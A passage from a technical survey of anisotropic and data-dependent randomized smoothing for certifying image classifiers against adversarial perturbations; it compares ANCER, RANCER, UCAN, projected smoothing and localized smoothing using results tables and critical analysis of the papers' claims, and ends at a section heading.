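| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.497 | 0.824 | 1.163 |
| CIFAR-10 | All four combined | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 1.289 |
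| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.995 | 1.531 |
| ImageNet | All three combined | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.981 |

The main results are in the combined rows, which show gains of 59% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet over the best ball for each input. These rows use several networks, so their averages are higher than any single network's. The other rows are more relevant to someone who deploys one network. Their gains range from 41% to 126% and are largest for networks trained with little noise.

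Other training methods gave similar combined results. For adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed as well as noisy images, the average rose from 1.011 to 1.573 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.428 to 1.965 on ImageNet. For MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, it rose from 1.007 to 1.481 on CIFAR-10. Eiras and colleagues also tried uniform noise, which certifies cross-polytopes. The average proxy radius rose only from 0.946 to 1.104 on CIFAR-10 but more than doubled on ImageNet, from 0.729 to 1.513.

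Per-input optimization can also fail. For the CIFAR-10 network that MACER trained at σ = 1, using the same σ for every input gave an average radius of 0.668. Searching for the best σ for each input should have matched or beaten that, but it reduced the average to 0.393. ANCER started from this solution and recovered only to 0.609, so its ellipsoids were smaller, even in volume, than the balls from plain smoothing.

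Averages can hide inputs on which a method does worse, so Eiras and colleagues also calculated the share of inputs on which ANCER's proxy radius was at least as large as those of both isotropic methods. For the networks in the table, this share was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on ImageNet. It was 90% and 93% with adversarial training, but only 69% for MACER on CIFAR-10. These shares include ties, so they presumably count inputs that no method could certify.

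A larger volume also doesn't mean that the ellipsoid contains the two balls it is compared with. It contains them only if its inscribed ball is at least as large as both, which was true on 83% of CIFAR-10 inputs for the networks in the table and 50% for MACER. Eiras and colleagues present the higher shares from the volume comparison as further confirmation that ANCER certifies supersets, but the inscribed ball is the direct test of that claim.

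The optimized ellipsoids were moderately elongated, with the largest σ_i up to five times the smallest on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1. Eiras and colleagues infer that the decision boundary could be five times closer in some directions than in others. The ratio is weak evidence for this, because each axis's length depends on the chosen noise as well as on the boundary. In the flat-boundary example with semi-axes 1 and s, any ratio was possible without changing the classifier.

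The search takes less time than certification. It needs 10,000 forward and backward passes, while CERTIFY needs about 100,000 forward passes. On the same graphics card, the average time per CIFAR-10 image was 1.6 seconds with a fixed σ, 1.8 seconds with the best σ for each input and 2.7 seconds with ANCER. For ImageNet, the times were 109.5, 136.0 and 147.0 seconds.

ANCER increases computation most at prediction. Every prediction requires the search, the certificate and the check against memory, so ANCER has no equivalent of the quick 100-draw prediction that a fixed σ allows. Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline uses where speed is not critical.

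### Ellipsoids that do not line up with the pixels

ANCER uses a diagonal covariance matrix, so the axes of its ellipsoids are always parallel to the pixel axes. This is why the exact superset condition allowed no gain in the flat-boundary example. A tilted ellipse avoids the problem because one axis can be perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, while the other runs parallel to it and can be arbitrarily long. Such an ellipse contains the best circle and never crosses the boundary.

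*Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon, 2022) describes the same problem in terms of rotation. ANCER may do well if the data spread along one of the coordinate axes. Rotating all the data makes the classification problem no harder, but ANCER's ellipsoids no longer fit. The paper therefore optimizes a full matrix, including its off-diagonal entries.

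An ordinary gradient step can ruin a covariance matrix by giving it a negative eigenvalue, which would mean a negative variance in some direction. Labarbarie and colleagues avoid this by treating the set of covariance matrices as a curved space, or manifold, and moving along its shortest paths. From a matrix C, a step in direction D leads to

C^(1/2) · exp(C^(−1/2) D C^(−1/2)) · C^(1/2),

where exp is the matrix exponential. The result always has positive eigenvalues. In one dimension, for example, an ordinary step of −0.2 from a variance of 0.1 gives −0.1, while this formula gives 0.1 · e⁻² = 0.014.

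They tested the method on the full MNIST test set, which contains small images of handwritten digits. The method certified more images than ANCER at almost every proxy radius, and its lead was greatest at large radii. ANCER was slightly ahead only at small radii for the network trained with σ = 0.12.

Rotation may not explain all of this gain. Labarbarie and colleagues used 20,000 samples for each gradient, while ANCER used 100. They also set κ to 0.000001, so their search optimized almost entirely for volume, which favours their method in a comparison by volume. ANCER kept κ at 2, which trades some volume for a larger inscribed ball. Their printed formula for the gap also lacks the factor ½. If their code has the same error, every certified length is twice what the theorem allows.

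The large number of samples is hard to avoid. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a symmetric matrix has 307,720 separate entries to estimate. Each noisy copy contributes a matrix of rank at most two, which carries information about at most two directions, so a gradient from 100 copies would give no information about most of the 784 directions.

RANCER, the method of Rumezhak and colleagues, avoids searching over rotations by using the eigenvectors of the training loss's Hessian at the input as the axes of the noise. This choice is based on earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who linked strong curvature of the loss to low robustness. RANCER then optimizes only the lengths of the axes (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), using gradient ascent from an isotropic σ, as ANCER does.

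The table shows certified accuracy by proxy radius for a single CIFAR-10 network. With fixed σ, accuracy drops from 56% at radius 0.25 to 1% at 0.5, so σ must have been small.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same σ for every input | 56% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Best σ for each input | 38% | 15% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
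| ANCER | 77% | 64% | 45% | 29% | 17% | 12% | 0.72 |
| RANCER | 82% | 68% | 48% | 36% | 21% | 13% | 0.80 |

When each region was measured by the radius of its inscribed ball, the average rose from 0.46 for ANCER to 0.53 for RANCER, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 48%. Moving from balls to axis-aligned ellipsoids increased volume much more than tilting the ellipsoids did.

Even the smaller gain may not come from tilting the ellipsoid. RANCER's published algorithm does not reward a larger inscribed ball, and it keeps each axis length between a lower and an upper limit around the initial σ, whereas ANCER allows no length below its starting value. Running the same algorithm with the axes aligned to the pixels would separate the effect of the tilt from that of these other changes, but Rumezhak and colleagues do not report such a run. The second row also suggests weak tuning,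 since the σ meant to be best for each input gave a lower average than a fixed σ.

The Hessian is a doubtful source of axes for another reason. The network, a ResNet-18, is piecewise linear, so the ten class scores have no curvature between its kinks. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, all its curvature there comes from the final step that turns the scores into probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. At least 3,063 eigenvectors therefore have eigenvalue zero, and any other set of perpendicular directions in the space they span would do equally well. The loss thus determines at most nine of the ellipsoid's axes, and the rest depend more or less arbitrarily on the numerical software.

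### Which directions should get more noise

Rumezhak and colleagues argue for more noise in directions of high curvature, where the network is least robust, because the extra smoothing would make the smoothed classifier robust there. ANCER's optimum seems to do the opposite, putting most of the noise on pixels that hardly affect the prediction. Both papers maximize the ellipsoid's volume, so they should not recommend opposite shapes for the same classifier.

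ANCER's pattern is right for a flat boundary, because adding noise perpendicular to the boundary does not extend the certified ellipsoid in that direction and shortens all its other axes.

The argument for RANCER's pattern works when the wrong region is thin, because more noise in the vulnerable direction then lets the smoothed classifier average that region away. Suppose f gives class B only in the strip where δ_1 is between 1 and 1.1, and class A everywhere else. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 along this axis, almost no noisy copies land in the strip. The gap is about 4.0 and the certified distance is about 1.0, roughly the near edge of the strip. With a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of copies land in the strip. The gap falls to 2.0, but the certified distance rises to 2.0, well beyond the strip.

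Which pattern suits a real network depends on whether its nearby wrong regions are broad or thin, and neither paper measures this. ANCER's noise maps suggest broad regions, at least in pixel coordinates. Rumezhak and colleagues also report some evidence against their own argument. When they set the lengths directly from the Hessian's eigenvalues, which puts the most noise where curvature is highest, the noise was too strong and the results got worse. Starting the optimization from the eigenvalues did not help either. The cause could be the overall amount of noise rather than how it was divided among directions.

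The RANCER paper describes the top eigenvector inconsistently. Its argument for the method treats this eigenvector as the least robust direction, but a later illustration with two-dimensional data calls it the safe direction, in which the ellipse should expand. The illustration shows a valley of low loss, which curves most across its width and least along its length, so the labels of the two eigenvectors are probably swapped. If so, the ellipse grows along the direction of low curvature, which agrees with ANCER. A plot of the optimized lengths against the eigenvalues would show what RANCER does on photographs, but the paper does not include one.

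### The cost of a full covariance matrix

RANCER took 19.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same graphics card. Most of the extra time goes into computing the Hessian and its eigenvectors. The card had 8 gigabytes of memory, so Rumezhak and colleagues had to reduce the number of images processed at once from 128 to at most 4.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. The memory procedure needs the shape of every certified region, so RANCER has to keep a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the storage per input at four bytes per number. The last column shows how the time for operations such as eigendecomposition and the matrix exponential grows, roughly as the cube of the number of coordinates.

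| Dataset | Coordinates | Diagonal Σ | 500 directions | Full matrix | Relative time for matrix operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3 KB | 1.6 MB | 2.5 MB | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 12 KB | 6.1 MB | 38 MB | 60 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 602 KB | 301 MB | 91 GB | 7 million |

Full covariance matrices for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take up 377 gigabytes, compared with 123 megabytes for diagonal ones. Full matrices for the 500 ImageNet images that Eiras and colleagues certified would take up 45 terabytes. Because the matrices are symmetric, storing only half of each would halve the space they need, but ImageNet would still require more storage than most users have. Labarbarie and colleagues expect their method to be feasible on CIFAR-10 but call ImageNet "very challenging".

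Correlated noise does not always require a full matrix. The brightness noise in *TSS* correlates every pair of pixels but can be described with only two numbers. RANCER could save most of its storage in a similar way if the Hessian has only nine informative directions. Nine vectors of 3,072 numbers take up 111 kilobytes, and a single σ could describe the noise in all the remaining directions. RANCER could then no longer optimize the ellipsoid's lengths in those remaining directions separately, and nobody has tested how much volume the ellipsoid would lose.

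*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses a low-rank covariance matrix, which spreads the noise over a limited number of directions. The method finds the 500 training examples closest to the input and adds noise in the directions in which they vary. The noise in each direction is proportional to that variation, and a single σ scales the whole shape. The method doesn't optimize the shape against the certificate, so it needs no gradient search and can handle correlated noise without a full matrix.

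Their aim is to certify changes that resemble the differences between real examples, and volume is a poor measure of that. With 500 neighbours, the noise can cover at most 499 directions, because subtracting the average removes one. If the input has more than 499 coordinates, the ellipsoid has zero width in the remaining directions. Its volume in the full space and its proxy radius are therefore both zero, however far it extends in the directions the noise covers.

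## Training a network to set the noise for each pixel

ANCER runs a new search for every input. A neural network can replace the search if it learns during training which noise suits which image. Hong and Hong tried this in 2022, and Hong and colleagues developed the idea further in October 2025 as UCAN. In both versions, a small network called the generator takes the input and returns two numbers for every pixel. The first is the standard deviation of the pixel's noise. The second is the noise's average value, or offset, which makes the pixel brighter or darker in all the noisy copies.

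ANCER's noise averages zero, so the offset is new. It is meant to move an image near a decision boundary toward the middle of its class, where random noise is less likely to change the prediction.

### The 2022 version

Hong and Hong's generator has four convolutional layers, a design taken from networks that sharpen low-resolution images. It then splits into one branch for the standard deviations and one for the offsets. A sigmoid function limits the values from both branches, because extreme noise can keep training from converging.

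The generator and the classifier train together on a weighted sum of three losses:

- the cross-entropy on five noisy copies of each image, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high score;
- |min σ_i − σ_0| / σ_0, which keeps the smallest standard deviation close to a chosen target σ_0;
- ‖μ‖, the L2 norm of the offsets, which discourages offsets large enough to distort the image.

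The target σ_0 serves the same role as the fixed σ in ordinary smoothing, since the inscribed ball has radius r·min σ_i. The other pixels can have as much noise as the classifier tolerates.

At L2 radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45%, compared with 16% for the best of three isotropic methods. On ImageNet at radius 2.5, it was 34%, compared with 25%. The gains were largest with strong noise, and Hong and Hong suggest that the offset may be the reason.

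They also tested what happens when an attacker changes the image before certification. They used PGD, a standard attack that follows the classifier's gradient, and let it change each ImageNet pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. At radius 0, their method's accuracy fell from 57% to 40% and plain smoothing's fell from 44% to 30%, so both lost about the same fraction. At radius 3, their method lost 43% of its certified accuracy and plain smoothing lost 50%. Such a perturbation can have an L2 norm of 24, more than six times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at σ = 1, so the experiment measures resistance to one attack and doesn't check the certificates.

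### UCAN's generator and losses

UCAN uses two networks in sequence. The offset network receives the image x and returns the offsets μ(x). The noise network then receives x + μ(x) and returns the standard deviations σ(x), so it can adapt the noise to the shifted image. A noisy copy is x + μ(x) + σ(x)·z, where z is standard normal noise and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. (UCAN also has versions that use the same noise for every input, but they did less well.)

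Each network ends in the function γ·tanh, whose values lie between −γ and γ, and a further constraint keeps the standard deviations positive. Hong and colleagues set γ to 1 for all three of their datasets, so no pixel's standard deviation can exceed 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8. The limit on the offsets is very loose, because pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an offset close to 1 can turn a black pixel almost white.

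The generator and the classifier again train together. There are two versions of the loss, one for each way of measuring the certified region:

- for volume, cross-entropy − mean σ_i;
- for the inscribed ball, cross-entropy − min σ_i.

The gap r does not appear in either version. It grows indirectly, because lower cross-entropy usually means that the classifier gets more of the noisy copies right. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign in the cross-entropy. Minimizing it as written would train the classifier to give wrong answers.)

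The mean standard deviation is only a rough substitute for volume, which depends on the geometric mean. Two pixels with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.505 and a geometric mean of 0.1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, both means are also 0.5. The first pair therefore scores slightly better under the loss, although its proxy radius is a fifth as large for the same gap. Only the mean of log σ_i is equivalent to the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, though Hong and colleagues say this of the mean of σ_i.

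The loss for the inscribed ball does not reward raising any standard deviation above the smallest one. Extra noise usually makes classification harder, so this loss tends to favour equal (isotropic) noise on all pixels.

UCAN's loss also has no penalty for large offsets, unlike the 2022 version's. Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and they describe the standard deviations in their example images as close to 1, the upper limit. If nearly all the standard deviations are that high, the certified ellipsoid is almost a ball, and most of the improvement must come from the offsets rather than the shape of the noise. Running the per-input generator without offsets would show whether this is true, but neither paper reports such a run.

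### Why a fixed offset leaves the theorem valid

Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, and f gives class A below 1 and class B above it. With noise of standard deviation 1 and no offset, p_A = Φ(1) = 0.84 and the certified distance is 1. An offset of −2 moves the noisy copies deeper into class A, which raises p_A to Φ(3) = 0.999 and the certified distance to 3.

This result is correct for a smoothed classifier that always adds −2, because a fixed offset has the same effect as replacing the base classifier f(z) with f(z − 2), whose output changes at z = 3 instead of z = 1.

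The argument fails if the offset changes with the input. For example, f puts the input 2.5 in class B. With the offset of −2, the smoothed classifier puts it in class A, as the certificate for x = 0 guarantees. But a generator given 2.5 as input might output an offset of +2, and the smoothed classifier would then return class B.

Hong and colleagues prove UCAN's guarantee by assuming that the noise offsets and standard deviations set for the clean input stay the same when the classifier receives a perturbed copy. They conclude that UCAN does not need ANCER's memory procedure. Eiras and colleagues, however, call certification with per-input noise "not necessarily sound" without such a procedure, so it is disputed what UCAN's certificates guarantee.

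Sun and colleagues give a guarantee that does not rely on frozen noise. They train a network to choose among three values of σ and smooth that network too, so their certificate covers the choice of σ as well as the class. At radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, they certify 6.65% of test images, while Hong and colleagues report 68% for UCAN.

### Certified accuracy at L2 radii

Hong and colleagues certified all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 random ones from ImageNet, with 100,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001. They used a two-layer network for MNIST, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They measured UCAN's certified regions by the radius of the inscribed ball and by the proxy radius, which they call ALM.

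The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the best result among the published methods Hong and colleagues chose for comparison, using ANCER's highest figure at each radius. Their comparison did not include the 2022 version.

| Radius | UCAN, inscribed ball | UCAN, proxy radius | 2022 version | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 84% | 75% | 85% |
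| 0.5 | 81% | 82% | 68% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 80% | 61% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 77% | 74% | 55% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 68% | 45% | 36% |
| 2.0 | 68% | 61% | 36% | 27% |
| 2.25 | 65% | 57% | 32% | 23% |

UCAN's accuracy falls slowly as the radius grows. Since no standard deviation exceeds 1, a radius of 2.25 requires a gap of at least 2.25. The classifier must therefore give the right class for at least 98.8% of the noisy copies, and it does so on 65% of the test images. The network that Cohen and colleagues' method produced at σ = 1 gave the right class for more than half of the noisy copies on only 47% of the images.

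ANCER's figures in this table are higher than those Hong and colleagues list in the UCAN paper, which are 67% at radius 0.5 and 34% at radius 1.0. Eiras and colleagues obtained those lower figures with MACER-trained networks. Networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method reached 77% and 53%, and Hong and colleagues used these higher figures to calculate UCAN's percentage improvements. With the higher figures, ANCER is slightly ahead of UCAN's inscribed ball at radii 0 and 0.25.

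On MNIST, UCAN certified 99% of images at every listed radius up to 1.25 and 97% at radius 2.25, where the best competitor certified 40%. The MNIST table contains another copying error, in which the row for Cohen and colleagues repeats all ten of their CIFAR-10 figures. Those figures start at 83%, while other smoothing methods reach 98% or 99% on these simple images. Correcting the row would probably not change the comparison at large radii, where newer methods are the strongest competitors.

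UCAN does less well on ImageNet.

| Radius | UCAN, inscribed ball | UCAN, proxy radius | 2022 version | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 71% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 66% | 58% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 62% | 49% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 58% | 44% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 54% | 39% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 46% | 51% | 34% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 43% | 47% | 30% | 32% |
| 3.5 | 38% | 42% | 24% | 19% |

Measured by the radius of the inscribed ball, UCAN's certified accuracy is lower than ANCER's at every radius from 0 to 1.5. Hong and colleagues attribute UCAN's weaker results at small radii to a less accurate classifier. The largest ImageNet gain they report is 121%, at a proxy radius of 3.5, where UCAN's certified accuracy is 42% and that of the best isotropic methods is 19%. Eiras and colleagues published no figure for ANCER at that radius, but its certified accuracy at 3.0 was 32%.

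The comparison by proxy radius is also unfair to ANCER. The same figures can be used in both comparisons for isotropic methods, but not for ANCER. Hong and colleagues copied the radii of ANCER's inscribed balls, so they compare the volume of UCAN's regions with the volume of the largest ball inside each of ANCER's.

### Why the two measures must come from different models

On CIFAR-10, UCAN's accuracy is higher by inscribed ball than by proxy radius at radii of 1.0 and above. At 2.25, its accuracy by inscribed ball is 65%, 8 percentage points above its accuracy by proxy radius. A single model cannot produce this result, because the geometric mean of the standard deviations is never below the smallest one. Any input whose inscribed ball has a radius of at least 2.25 also has a proxy radius of at least 2.25, so it would count toward both accuracies.

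The accuracies at radius 0 also differ, at 65% and 71% on ImageNet. At that radius a prediction only has to be correct, whatever the size of its region, so a single model would have the same accuracy by both measures.

Hong and colleagues probably trained one model with each version of the loss and reported each model only by the measure it was trained for, though the paper does not confirm this. The instructions in the code repository, *UCAN*, include commands for training and certifying the per-input generator, both with a method named "PersNoise_isoR" and an option named "IsoMeasure". These names suggest a separate model for the isotropic radius, but the instructions do not explain them or include a corresponding command for volume. If the models are separate, no single network achieves the results in both columns, and a user has to choose between them.

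### Results for L1 and L∞ perturbations

Hong and colleagues also trained per-input generators for other kinds of noise. The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by L1 radius.

| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best isotropic competitor | 74% | 62% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| UCAN, uniform | 84% | 82% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
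| UCAN, Gaussian | 81% | 77% | 72% | 66% | 61% | 56% | 47% | 0% |
| UCAN, Laplace | 75% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 57% | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The zeros follow from the certificates' formulas. All three kinds of noise have variance 1 before the generator scales them, and the generator can only scale them down. Uniform noise with variance 1 extends √3 (about 1.73) in each direction and cannot certify an L1 radius larger than that. With 100,000 draws, the limit is about 3.8 for Gaussian noise and about 6.3 for Laplace noise.

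For L∞ perturbations, UCAN with Gaussian noise certified 70% of images against changes of up to 8 brightness levels in every coordinate, compared with 32% for the best competitor. At 16 levels it certified 48%. These figures largely repeat the L2 results, since a change of 8 levels in all 3,072 coordinates has an L2 norm of 1.74, and UCAN's accuracy at L2 radius 1.75 is also 70%. The L1 results for Gaussian noise are within two percentage points of the L2 results wherever both exist. All three sets of results use the same certificate in different units, so they are not independent evidence that the method works.

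### Run time

The generator runs once per input, while the classifier runs about 100,000 times, so the generator adds very little computing time. On four V100 graphics cards, certifying an ImageNet image took an average of 27.43 seconds with UCAN and 27.09 seconds with plain smoothing. Hong and Hong had already published the same two times for the 2022 generator, so Hong and colleagues probably reused them rather than timing UCAN's pair of networks, but a second small network would hardly change the total. ANCER's search, by comparison, lengthened ImageNet certification by about a third in tests by Eiras and colleagues.

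## Fixing the noise shape from the data or the threat

ANCER and UCAN's per-input generator set the noise separately for each image. The alternative is to fix one covariance matrix before any input arrives and use it for every input. The noise distribution is then the same at x + δ as at x, so the ellipsoid theorem applies directly, without a memory procedure or an assumption of frozen noise. Prediction also takes the same amount of compute as in ordinary smoothing.

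The noise shape can come from the training data, which show what matters to most decisions, or from the threat, which is what an attacker can change. Eiras and colleagues doubt that one shape can suit every input, because in their toy problem the best ellipse for one input would work badly for the other.

### Averaging the noise that ANCER found

Eiras and colleagues tested this doubt on a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with isotropic noise of σ = 1. They averaged the covariance matrices that ANCER had found for the individual test images and used the average to certify every image. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy by L2 radius.

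| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Average certified radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same σ for every input | 45% | 35% | 25% | 9% | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Best σ for each input | 41% | 36% | 29% | 14% | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| ANCER | 44% | 41% | 35% | 15% | 0.871 | 0.992 |
| Average of ANCER's noise | 29% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.329 | 0.379 |

The averaged noise did worse than plain isotropic noise at every radius, and by volume too.

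The test is weaker evidence about noise shape than it seems, because averaging had removed most of the anisotropy. When every input has the same Σ, the proxy radius and the inscribed ball's radius are the same gap multiplied by different constants. The ratio of their averages, 0.379/0.329 = 1.15, is therefore the ratio of the geometric mean of the σ_i to the smallest σ_i.

The shape of such noise alone is unlikely to reduce accuracy at radius 0 from 45% to 29%. The overall noise level is a more likely cause, since ANCER gives strong noise to easy images because they tolerate it, and averaging passes some of that noise on to hard images that do not. A run with isotropic noise of the same overall level would have separated the two effects, but Eiras and colleagues do not report one.

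### Patterns and learned noise for a whole dataset

UCAN has two versions with fixed noise. In the simpler one, Hong and colleagues set the noise by a formula,

σ(a, b) = κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι,

where (a, b) is a pixel's position relative to the centre of the image, ι is the value at the centre and κ controls how fast the noise grows toward the border. They tried the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, for which pixels with equal noise form diamonds, circles and squares. The idea is that the centre of a photograph usually matters most. They scaled each pattern so that the average σ_i was about 1 and compared it with isotropic noise of σ = 1.

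The patterns improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified volume. When the certified region was measured by its inscribed ball instead, they helped only slightly, and they did worse than isotropic noise on CIFAR-10.

The two measures disagree, for example, on the circular pattern with κ = ι and coordinates from −1 to 1. After scaling, σ is 0.6 at the centre and 1.8 in the corners, with a geometric mean of 0.97. The ellipsoid's volume depends on the geometric mean, so the gap r has to grow by only 3% to match the volume of the isotropic ball. The inscribed ball's radius depends on the smallest σ, so r has to grow by 67% to match the isotropic radius. That would take, for example, a rise in the top class's vote from 90% to 98%.

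The second version learns the noise with a generator that has five linear layers. The generator receives a constant input, so each pixel's standard deviation and offset are the same for every image. It trains together with the classifier on the same kind of loss as the per-input generator. After training, these values are fixed.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generator learned to put less noise on the area that usually contains the object. It found no such area on ImageNet, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is probably because the images vary too much. The learned noise increased certified accuracy modestly when the certified region was measured by its inscribed ball, and much more when it was measured by volume. Hong and colleagues explain that the generator can reduce noise on important pixels and increase it elsewhere, which keeps the average high, but the smallest σ_i still limits the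 ball.

The largest gain was on MNIST, where proxy radii reached about 6. Some of it may come from stronger noise rather than a better shape. With 100,000 draws, r cannot exceed 3.8, so a proxy radius of 6 requires a geometric mean of at least 1.6. The isotropic classifier had σ = 1, so it could not certify a radius above 3.8 on any image. Isotropic noise with σ = 1.6 would have been a fairer comparison.

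Joint training may explain why UCAN's fixed noise worked while ANCER's averaged noise failed. UCAN's classifier was trained to handle the noise it would later receive, whereas the network in the averaging test had been trained only on isotropic noise of σ = 1. The centre-to-border patterns also support this explanation, since they improved the volume results without being optimized. Retraining the network on the averaged noise before certifying it would test this explanation directly, but neither paper does this. Joint training cannot remove the limit on the inscribed ball, however, because reducing the noise on the important pixels lowers the smallest σ_i.

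### Discarding directions in which the data barely vary

The axes of a noise shape taken from the data need not line up with the pixel axes. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi use principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The first p components form the columns of a matrix U.

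1. Compute Uᵀx, which for CIFAR-10 reduces an image from 3,072 numbers to 450.
2. Add isotropic Gaussian noise to those 450 numbers.
3. Multiply by U to turn each noisy copy back into an image, and classify it with a network fine-tuned on such images.
4. Count the votes and compute the radius R as usual.

The answer then stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder, which is a limiting case of an ellipsoid. It is a ball of radius R in the 450 retained directions and has unlimited length in the other 2,622. The classifier ignores the discarded directions, so noise of any strength there would leave the votes unchanged, as it did along the second axis in the flat-boundary example. The low-rank noise of Niazi and colleagues has the opposite effect, because their classifier still uses the directions that receive no noise.

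The cylinder's volume is infinite, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of valid images, whose sides have length 1. They prove that this part has a volume of at least

π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

where d is the number of pixel values. The factors before the last bracket give the volume of the p-dimensional ball. The last factor is a lower bound on the volume of a slice through the cube in the discarded directions, and t measures how far the slice passes from the cube's centre. Finding t took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

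The bound rises and then falls as R grows. It peaks at R = p(1 − 2t)/(2d), which is at most 0.073 for CIFAR-10 with 450 components. If the certified radius is larger, Pfrommer and colleagues use the value of R at the peak instead, so their figures can greatly understate the region's volume.

The table gives accuracy and the median certified volume of correctly classified images. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, 150 components were enough.

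| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER without memory | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The comparison gives ANCER an advantage because Pfrommer and colleagues left out its memory procedure and measured each ellipsoid as if the noise chosen for that image applied to all images.

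The radii in the retained directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the extra volume lies in the discarded directions. The projection, not the noise, provides the protection there, because a classifier that first discards a direction is immune to changes along it even without smoothing.

The immunity still has practical value, because ordinary networks are vulnerable in these directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network trained with noise of σ = 0.15, changing images only along low-variance components. The attack needed roughly four times the usual per-pixel limit to succeed as often as an unrestricted one, but it was much more successful than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognise the altered images.

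### A separate shape for each output

Some models make many predictions for one input. A segmentation network, for example, labels every pixel of an image. Each label depends mostly on nearby pixels, so noise on distant parts of the image does little harm to it. But every part of the image is close to some label, so no single noise shape suits them all. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) introduces localized smoothing, which gives each group of labels its own noise. The method divides the image into a grid and, for the labels in one cell, increases the noise with distance from that cell. The shapes depend only on the grid, so they are the same for every image.

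Each label gets its own ellipsoid, and the differences between the ellipsoids provide a further guarantee because an attacker has to use a single perturbation against all the labels. Suppose an image has two halves with one label each. Each label has noise of standard deviation 0.15 on its own half and 1 on the other, and both gaps are 1.28. A perturbation of norm 0.19, all in one half, can get outside one ellipsoid. Getting outside both takes a norm of at least 0.27, because the attacker has to divide the change between the halves. At any norm between those values, at least one label is certain to stay unchanged. With isotropic noise of σ = 0.15 and the same gaps, both labels would lose their guarantee at 0.19.

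For many labels, Schuchardt and colleagues find the worst division with a linear program. Let b_d be the squared change to pixel d, σ_nd the standard deviation that label n uses there and r_n the label's gap. The program looks for the smallest number of surviving labels, where the b_d may add up to at most ε² and label n can change only if

b_1/σ_n1² + b_2/σ_n2² + … ≥ r_n².

They tested the method on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset, using a 3 × 5 grid. In one comparison, isotropic noise with σ = 0.1 gave an average certified radius of 0.24 and a 46% overlap between predicted and true regions. Localized noise with σ between 0.09 and 0.2 gave a radius of 0.25 and an overlap 6 percentage points higher. Certifying large radii required the linear program. With σ between 0.15 and 1, the program reached a radius of 1.15, while certifying each label separately reached only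 0.45.

These comparisons gave both methods 10,240 noisy images per label. The grid needs 15 noise distributions, so localized smoothing used 153,600 noisy images in total. When isotropic smoothing was also allowed 153,600, it did better than localized smoothing at most accuracy levels. Localized smoothing kept its lead only among some of the more accurate models.

The results were better on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where a model classifies each paper mainly from its neighbours. The inputs are lists of binary attributes, so the noise deletes or adds attributes at random and the certified regions are not ellipsoids. With the same total number of draws, localized smoothing gave larger certified radii and higher accuracy, in some cases by more than 7 points. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how local the model is.

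### Shapes that follow what an attacker can change

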